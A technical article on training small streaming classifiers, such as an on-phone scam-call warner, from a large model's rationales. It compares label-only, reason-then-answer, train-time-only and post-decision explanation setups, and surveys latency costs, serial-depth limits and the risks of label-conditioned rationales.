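# Training small streaming models on a large model's reasoning, without running the reasoning

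## What it means to train on reasoning and run without it

Training on reasoning and running without it is a way to build small, fast machine-learning models. A large language model writes an explanation of why each example in a set should get a certain label. Engineers then train a much smaller model on both the explanations and the labels, and in use the small model outputs only labels. The method is most appealing for systems that must keep making decisions while speech, text or sensor readings are still arriving, because they seldom have time to write anything before each decision. There is little direct evidence for that use. Most experiments so far have involved ordinary classifiers, which read one complete text and label it once.

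The large model that supplies the training targets is the *teacher*, and the small model that learns from them is the *student*. *Distillation* is training a student on a teacher's outputs. In the simplest version, those outputs are only labels, such as "scam" or "legitimate". The student has usually already learned general patterns of language or sound from a large body of data. *Fine-tuning* is the further training on one task's examples.

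Language models process text as tokens, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats as the basic units of text. A token is often a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a model runs its network once for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. A *single pass* is one run of the network over the input, with no generated text in between. A *reasoning trace* is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Rationale* is a broader term for any text that gives reasons for a label, including text by a writer who already knew the label. Such a writer may be giving plausible reasons for an answer that something else had determined, which is called post-hoc rationalisation.

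A *streaming model* decides repeatedly while its input is still arriving. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, describes the requirement as working chunk by chunk using only past information. The input that has arrived by a given moment is the *prefix*. In *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* (2026), a test of question answering over live audio, the sound arrives in chunks x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At the end of chunk k, the model either speaks or stays silent, based only on the prefix x₁ to xₖ.

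Suppose a small student model on a customer's phone follows the live transcript of a call and shows a warning if the call looks like a scam. Months earlier, a large teacher model read several thousand recorded calls and wrote a rationale for each. In one recording, the caller says he is from the bank's security team, reports a suspicious payment, asks the customer to stay on the line and not to talk to branch staff, and then asks her to move her savings to a "safe account". The teacher's rationale is that the caller claims to speak for the bank, cuts the customer off from anyone who could check his story, and wants money sent to an account she does not control. The student has to warn the customer before she transfers the money. Twenty seconds into such a call, the transcript prefix contains little more than a greeting and the name of a bank, and a genuine call could begin the same way.

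### Four arrangements

Engineers could build the scam warner in at least four ways, which differ in what text the teacher supplies, what text the student writes once it is in use, and whether that text can change the warning.

| Arrangement | What the student trains on | What the deployed student writes | Can that text affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Labels | Nothing beyond the decision | There is no such text |
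| Reason-then-answer student | Reasoning traces and answers | A trace before each answer | Yes |
| Train-time-only reasoning | Labels and rationales | Nothing beyond the decision | There is no such text; the rationales have already shaped the network |
| Run-time explanation after the decision | Labels and rationales | Reasons after each decision | Not the decision it explains |

Training on labels alone can work well. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, used it to build a real counterpart to the invented scam warner. Their network takes the raw audio of a call, gives its first fraud score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. Its only supervision was one label per call, fraudulent or not, with nothing to mark the sentence that gave the caller away. On 320 synthetic English test calls, the network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.9953,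 meaning it would score a random scam call above a random legitimate one more than 99 times in 100. That figure is for complete calls, and Vo and colleagues did not train the network to score calls correctly early on.

The labels can also come from a large model and can attach to particular moments. In *HiThink Turn*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted a voice assistant to stop talking as soon as a user's interruption called for a response. They had a language model judge successively longer prefixes of each utterance, and they labelled the earliest one that showed the user wanted a response. A teacher can therefore pass on a good deal of judgement, including judgement about timing, through labels alone. Anyone who adds rationales has to show that they improve on a *label-only baseline*, which is the same student trained on the same examples without the rationales.

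A reason-then-answer student writes its own trace every time it answers. A well-known example is the set of six small models that DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, released on 20 January 2025 with its large reasoning model R1. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company fine-tuned existing open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning on the students. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in a hard 2024 mathematics contest on a single try, while GPT-4o, which did not write long traces, solved 9.3%.

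When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text can change the outcome, because the network reads its own trace as it produces the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined several of the DeepSeek students and found that answer tokens consistently drew on reasoning tokens, and that small changes to the network's internal activity during the reasoning could flip the final output. This is evidence that the reasoning influences the answer, but it does not establish that the trace is a complete or accurate account of what produced the answer, a stronger property called *faithfulness*. A scam warner that worked this way would write a few sentences about the caller before every verdict, including the many verdicts of "nothing suspicious yet".

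In train-time-only reasoning, the student learns from rationales during training but doesn't write them when it runs. For example, in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attached two output layers, or heads, to one language model. In training, the model received a sequence of the input, the teacher's rationale and the correct label. The classification head made its prediction from the network's state at the last token of the input, just before the rationale began. The reasoning head learned to predict the sequence token by token, including the rationale. No position in the network has access to later ones, so the classification head could not use the rationale as input, even during training. But the two heads shared the body of the network, and errors in predicting the rationale adjusted its weights.

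At inference, Xu and colleagues gave the models only the input and ignored the reasoning head, so any benefit from the rationales had to be in the weights already. Across seven language-understanding tasks, the average scores of four such models were between 0.65% and 5.47% higher than those of label-only classifiers on the same networks. These gains are useful if they hold up, but they come from single training runs. All seven tasks also provide the complete text, so the results don't show how the method performs on a prefix.

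A scam-warning model trained this way might well have learned from the rationales that it is a bad sign when a caller isolates the customer, but it would still output only a score. If the customer asked why her phone was warning her, the engineers could show her what the teacher model had written about a different call, but that wouldn't explain this warning.

The remaining arrangement, *run-time explanation*, does give her something to read. The deployed system produces text that gives reasons for a particular decision, and in the version relevant here it does so after deciding. In *S-MARC*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a model that follows a two-person conversation and labels each second by whether the speaker is informing or requesting, and whether they are carrying on or interrupting. A second component then looks up relevant earlier sentences and writes a short justification.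 Because this component uses the label as an input, the justification for a given second cannot change that second's label.

Such a system can be trained on the same kind of data as one that reasons only during training. Pan, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in *Enabling Conversational Behavior Reasoning Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech*. A large model wrote a rationale for each second of simulated dialogue, using only the text up to that second, and people checked and corrected the roughly 37,100 results. Pan and colleagues then trained a component to write similar rationales in use. Other engineers could instead train a student on the same texts through a reasoning head and discard the head before deployment, so that the deployed system writes no rationales.

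### What written steps cost

The main argument against writing out reasoning in a stream is the time it takes. Suppose a reasoning trace has T tokens, the answer takes one more, and each pass through the network takes time τ. A student that reasons before answering needs (T + 1) × τ per decision, compared with τ for a student that answers directly, so it takes T + 1 times as long on any hardware.

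Suppose each pass through a small model takes 20 ms. Generating a trace of 100 tokens then takes 2 seconds, so the answer arrives after 2.02 seconds instead of 0.02. The turn-taking model of Chen and colleagues processes audio in 240 ms chunks and must make a decision on each. If it generated a trace for every chunk, more than eight chunks would pass during the first trace, and the backlog would keep growing because each second of audio would require about 8.4 seconds of computing.

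The same sum gives the longest trace that fits. If a decision is due every Δ milliseconds, T can be at most Δ/τ − 1. With Δ = 240 and τ = 20, that is 11 tokens, about enough for "caller claims to be bank, asks for transfer". *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes a speech model with a similar limit. The model must finish its work inside each 160 ms chunk, and its designers capped the text channel that carries its control decisions at 10 tokens per chunk; anything longer spills into the next. Chen and colleagues report a mean model latency of 160 ms, so only 80 ms of each 240 ms chunk remain, enough for four more tokens at the assumed speed.

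Other deadlines are at least as tight. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025), a survey of models that listen and speak at once, puts the limit for computing each action at under 200 ms. *Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (2025) uses a small model on the user's device to process audio in 100 ms chunks, on the grounds that anything that runs so often must be extremely light.

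A hundred tokens is also a fairly short trace. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the large model uses fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1, but averaged 8,793 on a set of competition mathematics problems. At 20 ms per token, that average would take nearly three minutes.

The formula counts only the passes that must happen one after another. It leaves out the time both kinds of student spend reading the new input, which a network can do for many tokens at once. When the input is long and the trace short, reading takes up more of the total and the ratio shrinks. Measured differences are still large. Xu and colleagues found that their classifiers handled 96 to 142 times as many queries per second as the same networks did when they wrote out a chain of reasoning first. Queries per second measures throughput, not the wait for a single answer, but the gap is about what the formula gives for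 traces of 100 to 140 tokens.

Some streams are less demanding, and the scam warner's may be one of them. If it updates every 2 seconds, as the system of Vo and colleagues does, then at 20 ms per pass a 100-token trace just misses the deadline and a 50-token trace meets it with almost a second to spare. Delay alone would not rule out written reasoning there, but the cost of computing might. A processor that handles one pass at a time could follow 100 calls with a direct-answer student, but only one with a student that writes 50-token traces. Running many calls through the network together would raise both numbers, but the traces would still multiply the work.

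### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were training models on people's explanations well before language models could write usable ones. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites examples going back to 2007. The standard reference for free-text explanations is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a sentence or so on why the label was right. For a pair about a man leaning over a truck, for example, the worker had to point out that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

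Camburu and colleagues tried putting the explanation after the label and before it. A model that chose the label first and then explained it labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, essentially the same as the 84.01% for the same model without explanations. A model that wrote the explanation first and then chose the label from the explanation alone labelled just under 82% correctly, but its explanations were more often right, at up to 64% of a hand-graded sample, compared with 35% for the label-first model (counting only pairs that it had labelled correctly). They also tried train-time-only reasoning, before the term existed, by reusing the part of the label-first model that turns a sentence into numbers, without the explanation writer, on ten other language tasks. It did significantly better than its counterpart without explanations on four of them, though the improvements were small,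 and significantly worse on one.

Collecting the explanations took 6,325 workers. By 2023, large language models could write rationales in bulk, and Hsieh and colleagues used these rationales as an extra training target for small models that did not have to produce them in use. A large model can also write its reasons before choosing a label, whereas Camburu's workers knew the label before they started writing.

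## Judging whether the task can be done without written steps

Before generating thousands of rationales with a large model, engineers should check whether a small network can reach the answer in a single pass. Some decisions require a lot of evidence but few steps, because the network can examine each piece of evidence separately and then combine the results. Others require a chain of steps, each starting from the result of the last. A network that doesn't write out intermediate steps has little capacity for a long chain, however good the rationales it trained on.

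Most of the scam warner's decisions need few steps in a row. Whether the caller claims to be from the bank, whether he keeps the customer on the line and whether he wants money moved are separate questions, so a network can work on all of them at once. Working out which of three accounts holds the customer's money after the caller has talked her through a dozen transfers would be much harder. The obvious method updates the answer after each transfer, which takes twelve steps in a row.

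### Why one pass allows only so many steps

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, using the output of the layer below. Within a pass, information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from a higher layer to a lower one. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass. Writing a token lets the model continue beyond that limit, because the token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, which can then start from a result the previous pass reached.

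Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a network must carry out between one readable token and the next. For a transformer with L layers that reads T tokens and represents each by D numbers, its length grows roughly as L × (log T + log D). The chain therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, but doubling the input lengthens it very little. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 model is 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. A single step of reasoning may take many operations, so these figures aren't enough to determine whether a model can do a particular task without written steps. They do suggest that a small student can do less reasoning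 between readable tokens than its teacher.

Recurrent networks carry an internal state forward from each token to the next. Their bound grows with L + T, so a longer input gives them more steps in a row. A recurrent streaming model could in principle update its record of where the money is at each transfer and have the answer ready when the caller stops talking. A transformer can't build up steps this way unless it writes something and reads it back.

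According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that writes no intermediate steps (usually called *chain of thought*) can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. This class excludes even the problem of telling whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. If the same transformer can write T intermediate steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. But theorems of this kind describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that a related theorem would guarantee failure for a common model with 7 billion parameters only when the prompt reached about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. For inputs of ordinary length, only experiments can show whether a model needs written steps.

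Many of those experiments use multi-digit multiplication. To multiply 12 by 34, start with the units: 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. For the tens, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. For the hundreds, 1 × 3 plus the carried 1 makes 4, and the product is 408. In general, number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Let sₖ be the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. Then digit k of the answer, and the carry it passes on, are

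cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10 and rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋.

In long multiplication, each carry depends on the one before. When both factors have four digits, the fourth digit from the right of the result already depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products.

Multiplication doesn't have to be as serial as the schoolbook method makes it look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it has circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The number of lines in a teacher's trace is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a task needs, since a network may be able to learn a method with fewer steps.

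### Keeping the answers and discarding the steps

The simplest way to remove written steps is to let a model reason, keep only its final answers, and fine-tune on those. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), using Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. They call any method that generates intermediate text "System 2" and answering directly "System 1". The student trained only on the final labels, which reasoning had improved.

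"Distilling System 2 into System 1" tests four methods of reasoning. In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers it. In System 2 Attention, the model rewrites the prompt to remove biased or irrelevant material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which is used to judge which of two replies is better, the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each criterion separately, and merges the scores. The fourth method is ordinary chain of thought.

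Yu and colleagues assumed they had no correct labels, so they used self-consistency to filter the targets. For questions with a short answer, they ran the method several times (eight for the Rephrase and Respond tasks), kept the majority answer, and discarded the question if there was no majority. For comparisons between two replies, they repeated the method with the replies swapped and kept only the cases where the same reply won both times.

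| Task and method | Direct answer | With written steps | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words (Rephrase and Respond) | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips (Rephrase and Respond) | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with biased text in the prompt (System 2 Attention) | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with people on the better reply (Branch-Solve-Merge) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
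| Grade-school maths problems (chain of thought) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Distillation clearly succeeded in the first four rows. The distilled judge produced 4 tokens per comparison, where Branch-Solve-Merge had needed about 2,100. It changed its verdict when the replies swapped places in 12.2% of cases, down from 30.4%, but the filter had selected for that kind of stability. On last letters, distillation explains only part of the rise to 98%. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, so more than half of the gain came from practice on the task. Without the filter, the student trained on reasoned answers reached 87.5%.

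Distillation failed on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. With written steps, the model scored between 36% and 64%, depending on the prompt and the number of sampled answers put to a vote. The distilled model scored about 7%, even with a vote over ten answers. Only 57% of its training targets were correct, which probably lowered its score, but correct targets alone don't seem to be enough. Kurtulush cites an earlier result from the paper that introduced GSM8K, in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when fine-tuned to write the steps and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the answer.

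The methods that transferred plausibly required little serial computation. Setting aside a biased remark depends on what the network attends to, and Branch-Solve-Merge scores its criteria in parallel by design. Coin flips fit this explanation less well because the model has to track a state, but the chains can be very short. Yu and colleagues' sample question involves two people.

### Removing the steps gradually

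The failure on mathematics might mean that one pass is too short for the task, or only that training on bare answers is a bad way to learn it. *Implicit chain of thought* is an attempt to teach a model the steps first and then have it answer without writing them. The earliest version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the teacher's internal states. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They fine-tuned a model to write out all the steps and the answer, then kept training it while deleting the steps from the training targets a few tokens at a time.

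For 12 × 34, the full target is the two partial products, 48 and 360, followed by the answer, 408. All three numbers are written with their digits reversed so that the units come first, which makes the trace "8 4 + 0 6 3". At the first stage the model no longer has to produce the 8, and at the second it no longer has to produce the 4 either. By the sixth stage it has to produce the answer directly from the question.

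Deng and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. It multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time with no written steps, while the same model trained only on answers got none right. The full trace for one of these problems is 246 tokens long, and the model that skipped it ran about 11 times as fast as one that wrote it out. For two four-digit numbers, accuracy was 100% with staged removal and 29% with training on answers alone.

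The training fails easily. Deng and colleagues removed eight reasoning tokens per pass through the training data, and training failed to converge on seven-digit products when they removed sixteen. They also had to reset the optimiser, which keeps running statistics on past updates, each time the target got shorter. Even then, of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and one failed. On eleven-digit products the model couldn't learn to work without any written steps, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as writing the full trace.

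The gains on GSM8K were smaller. Mistral 7B solved 38% of the problems after training on answers alone, 51% after staged removal of the steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, improved only from 28% to 31% with staged removal, but solved 74% when it wrote the steps out.

Multiplication shows that a network may be able to do a task in one pass and still fail to learn it from answers alone. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It got every test product right when the written steps were removed in stages during training, but fewer than 1% right with ordinary fine-tuning. A 12-layer network did no better with ordinary fine-tuning, so the failure was not due to having too few layers. The fine-tuned network quickly learned the digits at both ends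 of the answer but never learned the four digits c₃ to c₆. In the network that succeeded, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at various token positions, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed. Adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training target, for the running sum sₖ + rₖ₋₁ brought the two-layer network to 99% without any written steps.

Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependencies, meaning that digits far apart in the text affect each other. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line, and disappear if the digit products sit on a grid where each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the local rule from binary numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit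 numbers without an error. This is a strong argument about representation, but it offers little help to a single-pass student, because Wei's network applies its rule repeatedly and needed 4,106 rounds for the longest numbers.

The network that has absorbed the steps may also be less robust than the one that writes them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used staged removal on tasks much like following money between accounts, in which a model must update a state up to 25 times and report where it ends. As the transformer absorbed more of the steps, its accuracy dropped on sequences drawn from a different distribution. They attribute this to the network's ability to find a shallow shortcut that computes the final state in parallel, which can generalise worse than step-by-step updating. But they also proved that staged removal can teach a simplified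 transformer to compute parity (whether certain bits in a string add up to an odd number) without written steps, a task that is computationally hard to learn from answers alone.

### Longer and less regular reasoning

Staged removal has not worked well on the traces of modern reasoning models, which digress, backtrack and run to thousands of tokens, whereas multiplication traces have the same form every time. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another large reasoning model, and found that gradually shortening the traces brought little benefit. Cutting them off after a fixed number of tokens didn't save much either, because the student compensated by writing more afterwards.

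*Masked Distillation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, tests absorption with a 0.5-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The student learned to produce the teacher's solution from the problem plus 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, uses two copies of the same model as teacher and student. The teacher gets the problem and some fraction of a reasoning trace, while the student gets only the problem. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. If the teacher gets the whole trace, the student learns to respond as though it had the trace too.

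On GSM8K, a student of 4 billion parameters trained with this full version solved 91.4% of the problems, compared with 86.1% before training and 94.2% for the teacher. But it wrote about 300 tokens per problem, far more than a numerical answer requires, so it was presumably still showing its working in the solution. At the 20 ms per token assumed earlier, 300 tokens would take 6 seconds.

Graph colouring is a better test of whether a model can do without written steps. The model must assign colours to ten points so that no two connected points match. The student that absorbed the whole trace averaged 67 tokens per response, about enough to list the colours, and solved 11.5% of the problems, compared with 29.2% for the untrained student and 91.9% for the teacher. Students that absorbed between 30% and 70% of the trace solved 96% to 98%, more than the teacher, but wrote more than 3,000 tokens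 each time. On Countdown, partial absorption matched the teacher's accuracy but saved only a few hundred tokens.

Kalwar and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's colourings, without any trace. That student solved 88.7% of new graphs of the kind it had trained on, again in about 68 tokens, but only 11.4% of denser graphs that needed six colours. The teacher's score also fell on the denser graphs, but only to about 45%. Testing only on the familiar kind of graph would have suggested that the task needs no written steps.

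### Comparing the teacher with and without reasoning

One test to run before training is to have the teacher label a few hundred examples that already have trustworthy labels, once directly and once after a reasoning trace, and subtract the first accuracy from the second. The comparison is fair only if the teacher can't write out its reasoning in the direct answers. Kurtulush limited these to 32 tokens on most tasks. When the labels form a fixed list, the method in *ThinkJev* (2026) is cleaner because it doesn't require interpreting generated text. It gives each option a letter and reads the model's probabilities for those letters immediately after the prompt, then again after the model writes a thought.

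Kurtulush measured how much written reasoning improved the scores of three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It added 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and a harder mathematics set, but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Without reasoning, the models may have answered some of these well-known questions from memory, which would make the benefit of reasoning look too small, so engineers should test with new examples of their own.

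Reasoning can change individual answers without changing the average score, so the changed answers are also worth counting. One of Kurtulush's models scored 90.5% on 800 ARC questions both with and without reasoning, but reasoning had corrected 39 answers and made 39 others wrong. If the corrected examples in a scam data set were all calls with an unusual story, they would matter more than their effect on the average score.

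If the teacher's accuracy is high and about the same with and without written steps, it doesn't need them, and a single-pass student that isn't too much smaller probably won't either. Training on the teacher's rationales is then less promising. If the teacher would have given the same label anyway, its stated reasons may be post-hoc rationalisation, and a label-only baseline will be hard to beat. Some guard models, which screen text for harmful content, gain nothing from reasoning. If accuracy is similar in both cases but low, the labels are usually unreliable or the evidence is missing. Reasoning can't identify a scam from only a greeting and the name of a bank, so a stream needs a separate comparison at each of several prefix lengths.

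The size of a large gap doesn't show much by itself. On a second test of judging replies, Branch-Solve-Merge improved Llama-2's agreement with people by 36 points, and the distilled model gained even more. On GSM8K the gap was 45 points and nothing transferred. Checking whether the gap widens with the number of dependent steps helps distinguish such cases. Kurtulush found that direct accuracy fell steadily as problems required more steps, while accuracy with reasoning barely changed. A task with that pattern is a poor candidate for a single-pass student, unless the traces are short and regular enough for staged removal. If the gap is about the same for simple and complicated examples, the written steps are more likely to be helping the teacher focus on the right things, and a student can often learn that from the answers.

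The test can be too pessimistic, since it measures what the teacher can do directly without practice. Llama-2 went from 30% to 98% on last letters after fine-tuning. The test can also be too optimistic, because the student has fewer layers than the teacher. Engineers can address both problems by running a pilot with the actual student. They would fine-tune it on a few thousand answers that the teacher reached by reasoning, leaving out the rationales, then test it on ordinary examples and on some that need more steps than any in the training set. If the student does well on the ordinary examples but collapses on the longer ones, as the graph-colouring student did, it has probably learned a shortcut, and the engineers should either keep some written steps or restrict the system to the cases it can handle.

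## Getting reasoning from the teacher, and spotting reasons made to fit the answer

Once a pilot suggests that a single-pass student can do the task, the engineers need rationales for several thousand examples. Their main decision is whether to show the teacher the recorded label before it writes each rationale. Without the label, the teacher gets some examples wrong, and the engineers usually discard its reasoning on those. If the label is in the prompt, the teacher can produce a rationale for every example, including those with a wrong label.

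Nearly all the experiments on this choice have used students that write out their reasoning before answering. A bad rationale can harm these students in ways that wouldn't affect a student that outputs only a label, so the findings apply only partly when reasoning is used just for training.

### Letting the teacher answer blind

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and much-copied version of the blind method in *STaR*. They used a single 6-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. Its prompt contained about ten questions with worked rationales, followed by a new question. The model wrote a rationale and then an answer, and they kept both only if the answer was correct. They fine-tuned the original model on the kept examples, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new batch, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising. With a separate large teacher, one round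 is enough. For the scam warner, the teacher would read a transcript, write its reasons and then give a verdict, and the engineers would keep the reasons if the verdict matched the recorded label.

The filter assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones. That is plausible on average, but the benefit depends on how easy it is to be right by accident. Suppose the teacher reasons soundly on a fraction q of the examples and gets all of those right, while on the rest its answer is right with probability g. The unsound share of the rationales that survive is then

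(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g).

With q = 0.6, the filter cuts the unsound share from 40% to 12% on a five-option question, where a guess is correct with probability g = 0.2. With two equally common labels, it cuts the share only to 25%. If 95 of every 100 recorded calls are legitimate and the teacher says "legitimate" whenever it has nothing to go on, 39% of the surviving rationales are unsound, barely below the original 40%. The filter would still remove unsound rationales for the scam calls, because "legitimate" is the wrong answer there.

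Blind generation also yields few rationales for difficult examples. Zelikman and colleagues found that progress stopped once their model could solve no new training problems, because a problem it failed added nothing to its training. A student with a separate classification head can still train on the label of a call the teacher got wrong, and loses only the rationale.

### Telling the teacher the answer

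When the model failed on a question, Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale in the same style as before, a step they called "rationalization". For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the model only has to explain why a grocery cart makes sense. The researchers then removed the hint from the training example, so that the model trained on the rationale as if it had produced it unaided. On a test of everyday knowledge, the full method scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than the same model fine-tuned on answers alone and about the same as a model 30 times larger.

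A rationale that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct label is *label-conditioned*. In theory, it needn't be any worse than a blind one. Let p(r | x) be the probability that the blind teacher writes rationale r for input x. Keeping only the rationales that end in label y is the same as sampling from

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).

If a hint made the teacher choose, in these proportions, among the rationales it might have written blind, the teacher would produce the same texts as the filter. The hint would also save a lot of work, because the blind method needs 1/p(y | x) attempts on average for each rationale it keeps.

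Language models don't reliably respond to hints in this way. The label becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the model can use it as a premise. If the rationale opens with "this is a scam", almost any detail of the call can follow as a sign of fraud. The teacher is working backwards from the verdict (post-hoc rationalisation). The student then has to predict the same text from the transcript, without the label the reasons depended on, so at worst it learns to commit to a verdict early and find support for it afterwards.

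The following invented rationales are for the recording described earlier, in which the caller reports a suspicious payment and wants the customer's savings moved to a "safe account".

| What the teacher sees | What it writes |
|---|---|
| The transcript | The caller reports a suspicious payment, which real banks also do. But he tells her not to talk to branch staff, and a bank has no reason to keep a customer away from its own branch. He wants her savings in an account she does not control, although a bank could simply freeze the old one. Scam. |
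| The transcript and the label "scam" | This is a scam. The caller names a well-known bank to win her trust and sounds calm and professional. He mentions a suspicious payment to alarm her, then presses her to act. These are typical signs of fraud. |
| The transcript and the wrong label "legitimate" | This is a genuine call. The caller names the bank and sounds calm and professional. He mentions a suspicious payment, as a security team would, then helps her to protect her savings. |

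The rationale for "scam" in the middle row relies on details that would fit a genuine call just as well, and the bottom row uses nearly the same details to support the opposite answer. A student trained on many such rationales would learn to focus on the bank's name and the caller's manner. The blind rationale includes a point in the caller's favour, then relies on things a real bank wouldn't say.

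The contrast won't always be this clear. A hint can lead a teacher to a relevant detail it had missed, and a teacher without the hint can settle on "scam" at the first line and fill in the reasons later. In a stream, label-conditioned rationales can also go wrong because the label may depend on something the caller says after the prefix ends.

### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can test how readily a teacher justifies a label by giving it a false one. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with four-option science questions in *One Student, Many Teachers*. Their teacher normally saw the correct answer alongside the question. They replaced that answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, let the teacher write out its reasoning, and counted how often the reasoning ended at the planted answer.

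The teacher gave the planted answer on 59.1% of 44 questions. A teacher that ignored the hint, had accuracy a, and spread its errors evenly over the other C − 1 options would reach the planted answer by mistake (1 − a)/(C − 1) of the time, which is 13.3% here. On 40 biology questions the rate was 62.5%, against 14.0% by chance. In one kind of trace, the teacher argued that the planted option was correct and that this ruled out the other three, including the true one.

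Ma and colleagues compared this teacher with one that had a *soft prompt* (a block of trained numbers placed before the question) and no reference answer. The comparison teacher reached the planted answer 15.9% of the time, almost exactly its chance level of 15.8%. It couldn't have followed the planted answer because it never saw it, so its low rate confirms that the chance calculation works but doesn't test whether its own reasoning produced its answers.

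The 59.1% probably also includes cases where the teacher simply accepted the reference answer. The teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, got 29.3% of the science questions right without help, while guessing would get 25%. A model with such low accuracy has no strong basis for rejecting a reference answer. A larger teacher might reject wrong answers more often, or it might write more convincing arguments for them.

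Students learned much less from the teacher that saw the answers than from the soft-prompt teacher. Averaged over four tasks, one student scored 21.2% before training, 22.6% after training with the answer-shown teacher, and 53.9% with the soft-prompt teacher. A different small model scored 39.3% before training, 42.4% with the answer-shown teacher, and 49.6% with the soft-prompt teacher. Ma and colleagues partly attributed this to post-hoc rationalisation, but the two teachers differed in other ways. The soft prompt had been trained on worked solutions, so it brought new knowledge. The answer-shown teacher was the student itself, shown the final answer, and its most likely next words overlapped with the student's by at least 85% before training, which left little to learn.

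Some of those worked solutions were label-conditioned too. The biology and tool-use data came without real reasoning, so Ma and colleagues gave a 235-billion-parameter model each question with its verified answer and asked it for a derivation. The student's biology score then rose from 32% to 62%, though the test had only 50 questions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the derivations from that of the answers, but it suggests that label-conditioned text from a strong teacher can be usable.

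Engineers can run the same test on their own teacher in an afternoon by swapping the labels on a few hundred calls. If the teacher often argues for the swapped label, its rationales contain little beyond the label, and labelling errors will do more harm. For example, if 100 of 5,000 calls had the wrong label and the teacher followed 60% of them, the training set would contain 60 fluent arguments for the wrong verdict. A teacher that hadn't seen the labels would probably disagree with many of the wrong ones. Before giving the teacher any hints, it therefore makes sense to run a blind pass and have someone review the calls where it repeatedly contradicts the recorded label.

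### Deleting mentions of the label

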